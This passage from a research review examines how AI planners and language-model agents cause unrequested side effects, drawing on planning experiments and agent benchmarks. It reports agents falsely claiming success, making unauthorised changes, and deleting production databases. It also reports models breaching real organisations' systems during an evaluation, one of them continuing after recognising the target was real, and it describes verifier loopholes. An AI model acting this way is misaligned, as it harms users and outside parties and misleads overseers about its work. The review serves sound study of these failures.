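A change in any of these would be a side effect under the broad definition, but few people would mind a truck parked at the wrong depot. Fuel is the most likely exception, because flying fast burns more of it. A plan can get every passenger to the right city and still leave a plane with less fuel than its owner expected. Sikes and colleagues removed the fast-flight action because it caused large differences in the fuel fluents. Removing it kept the tests manageable but excluded the side effect that was most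 like an unwelcome surprise.

### Building the test problems

The researchers turned each competition problem into a pair of models.

1. They chose five problems per domain, preferring those with few facts in the initial state so that the planner would finish sooner.
2. They rewrote each goal so that every plan for it ends in the same state.
3. They kept this problem as the agent model. For the human model, they copied it and deleted five random facts from the initial state.
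4. They repeated the random deletion five times for each problem, which gave 125 pairs of models.

The algorithm then had to find the smallest design that brings both bounds to zero. Such a design always existed, because putting the five facts back makes the two models identical, so each plan ends in the same state in both.

Because a missing fact counts as false, each deletion gives the simulated person a false belief. This represents someone who doesn't know about a hose well. In Blocksworld, however, deleting the fact that the arm is empty produces a person who thinks the arm is neither empty nor holding anything. Deletions also can't represent someone who believes the pail is on its shelf when a colleague has taken it away, because that requires adding a false fact. The simulated people also had no false beliefs about what actions do.

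Rewriting the goals matters even more, because the robot's choice of plan can then no longer affect the final state or surprise anyone. In the greenhouse, the equivalent goal would be watered plants, a used pail, an unused hose, intact lamps and no fire, and a person who could write that goal would already have prevented the accident.

### Run times

The researchers compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search that tries possible designs one by one. Each reported time for the first problem is an average over its five variants, and the domain averages cover all five problems.

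| Domain | Fluents per problem | Design search, first problem | Exhaustive search, first problem | Design search, domain average | Exhaustive search, domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 71 to 89 | 73.8 s | 387.2 s | 94.7 s | 415.5 s |
| Depot | 58 to 94 | 35.6 s | 188.6 s | 75.7 s | 396.4 s |
| Elevator | 38 to 81 | 3.7 s | 17.9 s | 4.0 s | 19.4 s |
| Logistics | 62 | 33.1 s | 50.3 s | 31.7 s | 48.9 s |
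| Zenotravel | 67 to 95 | 5.1 s | 23.6 s | 6.9 s | 30.2 s |

The design search was four to five times faster in four domains and about one and a half times faster in Logistics. The separate times for computing each bound help to explain this. In the first Blocksworld problem, one lower bound took 11.70 seconds and one upper bound took 12.64, and

$$32 \times 11.70 + 12.64 \approx 387.0$$

which is almost exactly the time for the exhaustive search. The same formula comes within 3% of the measured time in 23 of the 25 problems. Since 32 is $2^5$, the number of ways to choose from five possible changes, the exhaustive search probably had only the five deleted facts to choose from. It seems to have tried every combination before it found that all five facts had to go back.

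The times for the design search fit the same explanation. The search tries budgets of one to five changes, which takes about five calls to the planner, and then checks the upper bound once. For the first Blocksworld problem, this predicts 77 seconds, close to the measured 74. The advantage is smaller in Logistics because both methods have to check the upper bound, which takes 26 to 29 seconds there. Without that check, the design search is again about five times faster.

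A real designer would have many more options. If a problem offered ten changes and needed all ten, the exhaustive search would have to test 1,024 combinations, while the design search would call the planner about ten times. The design search's advantage could be much larger in practice. But each call would probably take longer, and the planner might propose many designs that fail the upper-bound check, which seems to have happened rarely or never in these tests.

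The check was also simpler than usual. With a limit of zero, the planner only has to determine whether any two plans end in different states, so Sikes and colleagues could use LAMA, which finds good plans quickly, instead of a slower planner that guarantees an optimal one. Finding an upper bound, such as the 5 in the greenhouse example, requires an optimal plan, so these run times don't indicate how long finding one would take on a competition problem.

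The number of fluents poorly predicts the time needed. The largest Zenotravel problem has 95 fluents and took 10 seconds, whereas a Blocksworld problem with 71 fluents took 74 seconds. Within a domain, larger problems tended to take longer.

Sikes and colleagues also compared the compilation that puts the human plan first with the flattened version. The compilation with the fixed order was faster in 4 of the 25 problems, slower in 20 and tied in one, so their figures don't support their claim that fixing the order brings a small improvement. Most of the differences were below 3%, so a user could choose either version.

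The preprint and the thesis contain the same run times. Sikes correctly concludes in the thesis that the method achieved "perfect goal state alignment" in every domain. The abstract of the 2026 paper by Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan describes the benchmark tests as showing that the method effectively reduces goal state divergence. But the problems were constructed so that a perfect design always existed. The result is therefore about speed, since the algorithm finds that design within two minutes on average, even for the slowest problem. No people took part, so the experiments can't show how far real people's expectations are from what robots do.

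### A test without a guaranteed solution

An appendix to the thesis describes a more informative experiment. Sikes created three new versions of each Elevator problem by randomly adding facts to the initial state as well as removing them, and checked only that each new version still had a solution. She then allowed the designer between one and five changes and recorded the lowest bounds the designer could achieve with each number of changes.

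Both bounds fell as the budget grew, and one problem reached zero on both. Some improvement was expected, because a designer with more options can usually do at least as well. Sikes singles out one problem for reaching zero, which is more informative because it suggests that five changes may often leave some divergence when nobody arranges the problem in advance, even in a small world of lifts and passengers. The main search algorithm requires a lower bound of zero, so it would return nothing within that budget for a problem whose lower bound stays above zero. But the experiment covers a single domain, and random errors may be harder or easier to repair than the mistakes people make.

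### Plans that spare other agents

Klassen and colleagues tested plans that minimise fluent, policy or goal side effects. Their problems had to include other agents, so the competition domains needed more extensive changes. Besides the Canadian wildlife domain, they adapted three domains in which agents can easily get in each other's way. According to *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, the agents are aircraft in Zenotravel, hoists that store crates in Storage, and robots that paint floor tiles in Floortile. No robot can stand on a painted tile, so one robot's work can block another's path.

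The table adds up the side effects in the ten distinct problems that Klassen and colleagues tested. "Ordinary" plans ignore side effects.

| Domain | Fluent side effects: ordinary, fluent-preserving | Policy side effects: ordinary, fluent-preserving, policy-preserving | Goal side effects: ordinary, fluent-preserving, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wildlife (1 problem) | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
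| Zenotravel (3 problems) | 17, 13 | 9, 9, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Floortile (3 problems) | 16, 4 | 16, 11, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Storage (3 problems) | 27, 20 | 12, 10, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Total | 77, 50 | 40, 33, 11 | 6, 4, 1 |

The drop from 40 to 11 policy side effects is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored each plan on the same list of policies that they had told the planner to protect. An optimal planner can't do worse than an ordinary one on such a test. A harder test would score the plans on goals and policies that the planner hadn't seen. The fluent-preserving plans come closest to this, because the planner made them without the list. They reduced policy side effects from 40 to 33 and goal side effects from 6 to 4, so leaving the world mostly unchanged gave other agents only a little protection.

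Preserving fluents can even make side effects worse. In one Floortile problem, the fluent-preserving plan made 2 unrequested changes to fluents and the ordinary plan made 6, but only the fluent-preserving plan made another robot's goal impossible.

The evidence on goals is thin, since the ordinary plans blocked no goals in seven of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions about the number of side effects because so much depends on features of the domain, such as how many actions are irreversible and how closely the agents' goals are connected.

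The results don't include the plans' lengths or action costs, so it is unknown how much avoiding side effects adds to either. The increase could be large, because the compiled problems ignore the cost of the agent's own actions.

An ordinary plan took about half a second to compute. Including the time to compile the problem, fluent-preserving and policy-preserving plans took 6 to 31 seconds, and goal-preserving plans took 15 to 100 seconds. Goal-preserving plans take longest because the planner must also look for a plan for each of the other agents' goals. The researchers then added irrelevant objects to one Storage problem and recorded the total times below.

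| Irrelevant copies of each object | Ordinary | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 s | 7.9 s | 6.6 s | 17.1 s |
| One | 0.4 s | 54.2 s | 58.8 s | 31.1 s |
| Two | 0.4 s | 213.3 s | 209.6 s | 102.2 s |

The best plans had as many side effects as before, but the fluent-preserving one took 27 times as long to find. Klassen and colleagues partly blame their software, which writes out every possible action for every object before it compiles the problem, and expect a better implementation to help. For now, clutter that doesn't affect an ordinary planner greatly slows one that accounts for side effects, which matters in practice because most real homes and workplaces are cluttered.

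### Why learned models could make things worse, or better

Both sets of experiments used handwritten models. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) explains why such models rarely contain anything unexpected. The same person has usually written the model and the goal together, so the model includes little that the goal doesn't need. Someone who builds a plant-watering domain includes plants, water and tools, and probably never thinks to add a fluent for the heat lamps. The competition problems follow this pattern, since they are built on the assumption that the model includes everything relevant and the goal covers everything anyone wants.

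Klassen and colleagues expect this to change if software learns planning models from data, because the people giving goals would then know much less about those models. They list six reasons why a goal might be incomplete, which the greenhouse examples below illustrate.

| Reason | Example in the greenhouse | Likely effect of learning the model |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't realise that a side effect is possible | They don't know that hot lamps shatter when wet | More common, because nobody had to think the situation through to write the model |
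| The person misunderstands what a fluent means | They take "watered" to mean damp soil, but it means wet leaves | More common, because the person didn't choose the fluents |
| The person doesn't know that a fluent exists | They want intact lamps but don't know that the goal could mention them | More common, for the same reason |
| The model has no fluent for the side effect | Nothing in the model represents fire | Less common if the learned model has a large vocabulary |
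| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible | The hose action has no effect on the lamps | Possible with any inaccurate model, and a fuller goal might not help |
| The person expects the agent to use common sense | They assume that no robot would risk a fire | More common if untrained people give goals in ordinary language |

A large vocabulary is also the main reason for optimism. If a learned model has a fluent for broken lamps, a planner can detect that using the hose would break them, even though the person never mentioned lamps. It can then avoid the hose or ask about it. Klassen and colleagues therefore see learned models as both a threat to safety and a research opportunity.

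A program that learns only the effects that matter for watering plants will leave out the lamps, just as a human modeller would, so Klassen and colleagues want researchers to work harder on learning the other effects too. A richer model would also contain more irrelevant objects, which slowed down their planner in the Storage problem. They acknowledge that the field needs more efficient algorithms.

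Their paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how often any of the six things happens. The last one seems the most pressing, because people already give software instructions in ordinary language, and automatic translations into PDDL can omit intended effects, as they did for the eggless cake.

### What a test of real expectations would need

Klassen and colleagues suggest new benchmarks or competitions for avoiding side effects in planning, similar to the existing small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Such a benchmark would need domains with many fluents unrelated to the goal. Measuring gaps between people and agents would also require human participants.

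One could run it as follows. Each participant reads a description of a robot and its surroundings and gives it a goal in their own words, which the researchers leave as it is. The participant then records what they expect to be true when the robot has finished, fluent by fluent, with the option of saying that they have no expectation. If $E_j$ is the state that participant $j$ expects and $A$ is the achieved state, their divergence is

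$$D_j = |E_j \,\Delta\, A|$$

counted only over the fluents about which they had an expectation. The order of the steps is important. A participant who reads the question "Will the lamps be intact?" before giving the goal may think of the danger for the first time and ask for something else.

With these data, the researchers could test the bounds directly by computing them from their assumed human model, over the same fluents, and counting how many participants fall outside them. A participant outside the bounds either has beliefs that differ from the assumed model or has drawn the wrong conclusion from correct beliefs. The proof that the true divergence lies within the bounds assumes that neither happens, and experiments with simulated people can't measure how often either does.

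The participants could then look at the achieved state and mark the differences they object to. This would test Sikes's assumption that a robot which matches people's expectations avoids unwanted side effects. It would also allow a fair comparison with other measures, such as the number of changed fluents, which might predict people's objections better. The existing experiments don't allow this comparison. Both use Zenotravel, but Sikes and colleagues removed an action from it, Klassen and colleagues turned its planes into separate agents, and neither group computed the other's measure.

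The closest existing test seems to be a user study in a 2026 paper by Tulli and colleagues, which also reports simulations of implicit goals. They gave each of 54 people one of two scenarios. In the first, the participant wants to visit a museum and also see the port, but doesn't mention the port because they believe the only way to the museum is by ferry. In the second, they ask for coffee and expect dark roast because they think the robot can't get into the fridge or pantry where the light roast is.

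Each participant watched two robots. One asked about every possible location or action, for a total of 22 questions in the museum scenario and 5 in the coffee scenario. The other asked a single question selected by the researchers' algorithm. When asked which robot they would buy, 37 of the 54 participants chose the second. If people had no preference, a split this uneven would occur in about 1% of studies. The preference was statistically significant in the museum scenario (20 of 28) but not in the coffee scenario (17 of 26).

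The study shows that people prefer answering one good question to answering many, but it doesn't measure how often their beliefs about a robot are wrong, because the researchers wrote the false beliefs into the scenarios. The participants' own mistakes may be more revealing. Only 68.1% of their answers matched the best way of carrying out the task. Error rates were 96% to 100% on the questions about loading coffee beans and 85.7% on whether to visit one of the stations.

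Tulli and colleagues interpret these errors as evidence that people's models differ from the robot's. An error rate of almost 100% could also mean that the question was confusing. Either explanation is a problem for methods that recover a hidden goal by asking people about it, since their guarantees hold only if people answer correctly.

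## Comparing final states in tests of language-model agents

Language-model agents that manage orders, calendars or files act on records that a computer can copy exactly. A tester can therefore observe the achieved state directly by copying the database before and after the agent's run and listing the differences. Deciding which differences are acceptable is harder, and somebody has to do it for every task.

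### From two copies to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to cancel order 17. The agent cancels it and also deletes the customer's work address.

| Record | Before | After | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | Pending | Cancelled | Required |
| Order 18 | Pending | Pending | None |
| Home address | Stored | Stored | None |
| Work address | Stored | Deleted | Unrequested |
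| Time of last update | 09:00 | 09:02 | Ignored |

A test that only looks at order 17 passes this run. To catch the deleted address, it must also check that nothing else changed. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this by sorting all differences into added, deleted and modified records. Each difference must match a change that the task requires or lie in a field that the test ignores, such as the time of the last update. If every difference does so, the run is clean, and

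$$\text{Pass} = \text{clean} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{every required change occurred}]$$

In the example, the required change occurred, but the deleted address sets "clean" to 0, so the run fails.

A clean run has no fluent side effects in Klassen and colleagues' sense, apart from any in the ignored fields, because the reference state is the initial state plus the required changes. A customer who expects nothing beyond their request would expect the same state, so for that customer the test also detects any goal state divergence. But a run could pass the test and still surprise a customer who assumes that cancelling an order also triggers a refund.

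Agent-Diff has 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Without documentation for the services, the nine models tested passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the tasks. These figures don't show how often agents make extra changes, because a run counts as a failure whether it does too little or too much.

Comparing final states does catch agents that wrongly report success. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a "hub", a recent Box feature. It tried an older feature that didn't work and then reported that it had finished.

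### Which final states count as correct

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents by comparing final databases. The agent serves a customer, played by another language model, and can change the records of a shop or an airline. To succeed, it must give the customer the necessary information and leave the database identical to the one produced by an annotator's list of changes. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

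Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check whether an agent has changed unrelated records. This contradicts the description by Yao and colleagues, in which the final database must be identical to the expected one. If an agent deleted an unrelated address, the two databases would no longer match.

Requiring one exact final state is fair only if the task has one correct outcome. If a customer has no preferred payment method, the agent might charge either of two cards, and the test would wrongly reject one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until they were certain that each task had a single outcome. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities. Sikes and colleagues similarly rewrote their planning goals so that every plan ended in the same state. Both changes simplify scoring, but they also remove requests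 that leave the outcome open, where people and agents probably disagree most.

Agent-Diff can accept several final states because its requirements may be loose. For example, a test may require only that a message contain a certain phrase. Somebody still has to foresee the acceptable variations. Language models drafted Agent-Diff's requests, required changes and forbidden side effects. Human reviewers then checked that an agent could carry out the tasks and made some requests vaguer. The reference state in both benchmarks is therefore an annotation, and no user described the expected result before the agent acted.

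An agent can also break a rule and still leave the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might return an item without first asking the customer to confirm, which violates the shop's policy but produces the right final records. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), τ-bench can also check an agent's actions and messages, but these checks don't count toward the main score for most tasks.

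*MUA-RL* (2025) explains that a later version, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also change things. This is more realistic, since customers who call technical support often have to press buttons at home. But if both parties act, a difference between the two copies no longer shows that the agent caused it, and a tester would need a record of each party's actions to tell who did.

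### Extra changes that tests miss

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) tests agents in simulated everyday apps and checks for unrequested changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined how reliable such checks are by taking runs that completed a task correctly, adding an error by hand, and observing whether the benchmark's own tests still passed them.

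In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. If the agent sends one of the requests twice, the run still passes, because the tests don't count the requests. They check that no old request has changed, and they match each new request to the person who owes the money.

Abrich examined 48 tasks from 16 templates, each of which generates similar tasks with different details. Repeating the last action created extra changes in five templates. AppWorld's tests caught these changes in three templates but missed them in the other two, which account for six tasks. Adding one line to count the new records fixed the tests for both templates.

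WorkArena, which tests agents on business software in a web browser, can miss it when an agent fills in a field that isn't part of the task. A script on the page sets a flag when this happens, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the test reads it. In all 36 valid comparisons, a run with an extra field passed when the test ran once after submission. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in a follow-up with 12 fields.

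The same tests rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other nine turned out to have the correct result anyway. But these numbers don't estimate how often the tests fail in practice, because Abrich chose the errors after reading the test code. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, though the code and evidence are public.

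Developers also use AppWorld's tests to train agents, so errors the tests miss go unpenalized in training. Abrich shows that three published training methods would give a run with the duplicate payment request the same full reward as the correct run. Training would neither encourage the duplicate nor correct it, which is the kind of indifference that Amodei and colleagues described. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call. All 29 failed the task, so the gap in the tests did not let any of them pass.

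Even a perfect comparison of the two copies misses any effect the agent has undone. For each required effect $j$, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) counts how many times the agent caused it during the run, $x_j$, and how many of those effects are still in place at the end, $\ell_j$. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, then $x_j = 2$ and $\ell_j = 1$. The final balance is correct, but the customer was briefly short of money. A database that keeps a list of transactions would still show both charges and the refund, much as the fluent hose_used records how the robot watered the plants.

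### How often agents change something extra

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unrequested changes separately from task success. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of conditions for success and a list of changes that the user has authorised. The test takes the agent's successful changes from a log, replays them to obtain the final state and checks the conditions. It then computes

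$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus A$$

where $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes in the log $\tau$ and $A$ is the set of authorised changes, including a few for bookkeeping. The researchers call this set collateral damage, although it includes harmless changes too.

Eleven models each attempted every task once, which gave 2,211 runs. The agents met the conditions in 89.2% of the runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the conditions, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

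That last figure can be misleading because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. These tasks have no conditions for success, so every run counts as successful, even one that forwards the wrong email. They account for about 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorised change. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

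For those 156 tasks, where the request was clear, the published totals imply that about 35% of failed runs included an unauthorised change, a much higher share than among successful runs. An agent that replies to the wrong email, for example, misses the goal and also makes a change nobody wanted. But because most runs succeeded, about 60 of the roughly 145 runs with an unauthorised change still met the conditions.

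The models differed widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Met the conditions | Made an unauthorised change | Acted without asking in ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

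GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were almost equally successful, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. All the models had instructions to ask if a request was ambiguous. A stricter policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Agents also made unauthorised changes more often when the target was connected to other records. They did so in about 21% to 22% of runs when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another app, compared with 9% to 11% in the other tasks. For example, an agent that had to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the internal ticket for the same outage.

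Some people would welcome that comment. To check their idea of authorisation, the researchers asked three annotators from outside the team to judge a sample of changes. In the 78 cases with a clear majority, the majority agreed with the test 72 times, but the annotators were divided on other cases. If only changes visible outside the workplace count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses finer categories. Its grading instructions distinguish requested actions, necessary side effects, expansions of the task and destructive shortcuts. A vague request such as "fix the build" gives the agent more freedom than "fix this test". The agent gets credit for telling the user about an expansion and how to reverse it, but only if the expansion is reversible. These distinctions are closer to how people judge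 an assistant, but applying them takes more judgement than comparing two databases.

Checking only the agent's own changes can also miss their side effects. *World of Workflows* (2026) uses a business system with 55 automatic workflows and about 4,800 further rules. In one example, one workflow lowers an employee's security clearance if they have more than three pieces of equipment, and another takes away equipment that needs a higher clearance than the employee has. An agent that assigns two new items can therefore cause the employee to lose an old one. A log of the agent's changes would contain only the two assignments, but a comparison of the whole database would also show the lower clearance and the missing item.

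### Coding agents that finish the task and do damage

Agents that write and run code can cause worse side effects than a stray comment on a ticket. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) mentions two cases from real use. In 2025, a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents complete a harmless request but cause harm in the process. It runs two tests on the final files, one for the task and one for a particular harm. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without appending the same text again. The agent prevents repeated text by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

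The researchers started with 200 ordinary programming tasks. A language model made a small change to each request, either leaving out a constraint or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for a harm that might follow. Another model then attempted the task. If it succeeded and caused the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the first model revised the request, for up to five attempts in total. This produced 1,046 tasks. The two language models that had rewritten the requests rated the quality of every task, and the researchers kept the 150 with the highest average ratings.

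They then tested four models that hadn't helped to build the benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On average, the models completed a task and caused the harm 58.2% of the time. The researchers kept only tasks that had already led another model to cause the harm, so this figure doesn't show how often everyday programming tasks end in harm. In the first round of rewriting, which was less selective, 16% of the attempts led to success with harm when one model did the rewriting, and 21% when another did. Even those requests were designed to bring out harmful behaviour, and the agents were weaker than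 the four in the table.

Three human annotators found only 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid, which is another reason for caution. If 16% of all the tasks were faulty and every faulty one had counted as a harmful success, the average would still be about 42%. The method can also undercount, since it looks for only one harm per task and can't detect damage that the agent later reversed. The results are good evidence that even recent models often cause this kind of harm when the request makes it tempting, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests make it tempting.

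### Requests that invite an unmentioned harm

*Just Do It!?* (2025) examines agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents tend to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or reliable, which the paper calls "blind goal-directedness". Its 90 tasks cover three patterns of this behaviour, and all nine models tested showed it at consistently high rates. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less able to carry out the tasks.

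The researchers describe agents that focus on how to do something before considering whether to do it, and agents whose actions don't follow from their own reasoning. Others justify an action only by saying that the user asked for it. Prompting the agents to consider the context or reflect on their actions helped only a little. A classical planner ignores the greenhouse fire because its goal and costs don't account for the fire. A language model may be able to describe the danger and still go ahead, so adding the missing fact to its model of the world might not be enough.

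Household tests use requests that don't mention dangers most people would take for granted. In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), an agent told to "cook some food" completes the task but leaves a fire hazard. The benchmark requires each action to be safe in the state where the agent performs it, and the final state to be safe. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions, which a plan must satisfy throughout.

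*IS-Bench* (2025) also checks what happens during the task. Its agents use models that process images and text, and even the best didn't consistently recognise and reduce risks in a simulated home. The main difficulty seemed to be noticing the danger. Reasoning about safety made the agents safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

The simulator in *IS-Bench* models only changes that the agent causes. It can't show whether an agent would interfere with someone else's activities, as in the example of the robot that takes sushi from a customer. It also can't include a child who walks into the kitchen while the stove is on.

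*SafeAgentBench* (2024) is less relevant to harm that instructions don't mention, because it mainly tests how agents respond to hazardous instructions. It has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones for comparison. Its researchers tested nine agent designs, each with four language models. An agent could refuse every openly dangerous instruction in such a test and still leave the stove on when asked to cook dinner.

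### An evaluation with a false initial state

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its evaluators had been wrong about the environment in which they tested its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises, run with an outside partner called Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

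| | What the evaluators believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | Live |
| Systems within reach | Simulated ones only | Simulated and real ones |
| Possible effects | Confined to the exercise | Could extend to outside organisations |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, where the model obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another run affected 15 real systems, including one at a company that the model hadn't targeted.

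The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity. Comparing the test environment before and after each run wouldn't have revealed the damage either, because the damaged systems were outside it.

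In the greenhouse example, the robot's model includes the hose and the person's doesn't. In this test, the prompt passed the evaluators' false belief about internet access on to the agent, so both had the same wrong model of the initial state. A goal state divergence computed from those two models would have shown no difference in internet access, so someone had to check the actual connection to find the error.

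The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks that stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Such a statement would have been easy to add, but evaluators who believed the models could not reach the internet had little reason to include one.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Mythos 5 recognised early that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped unprompted once it had concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and carried on each time. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, and says it is discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

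Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false statement in the prompt supports this view. The Opus 4.7 runs fit it less well, because the model continued after correcting its false belief. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.
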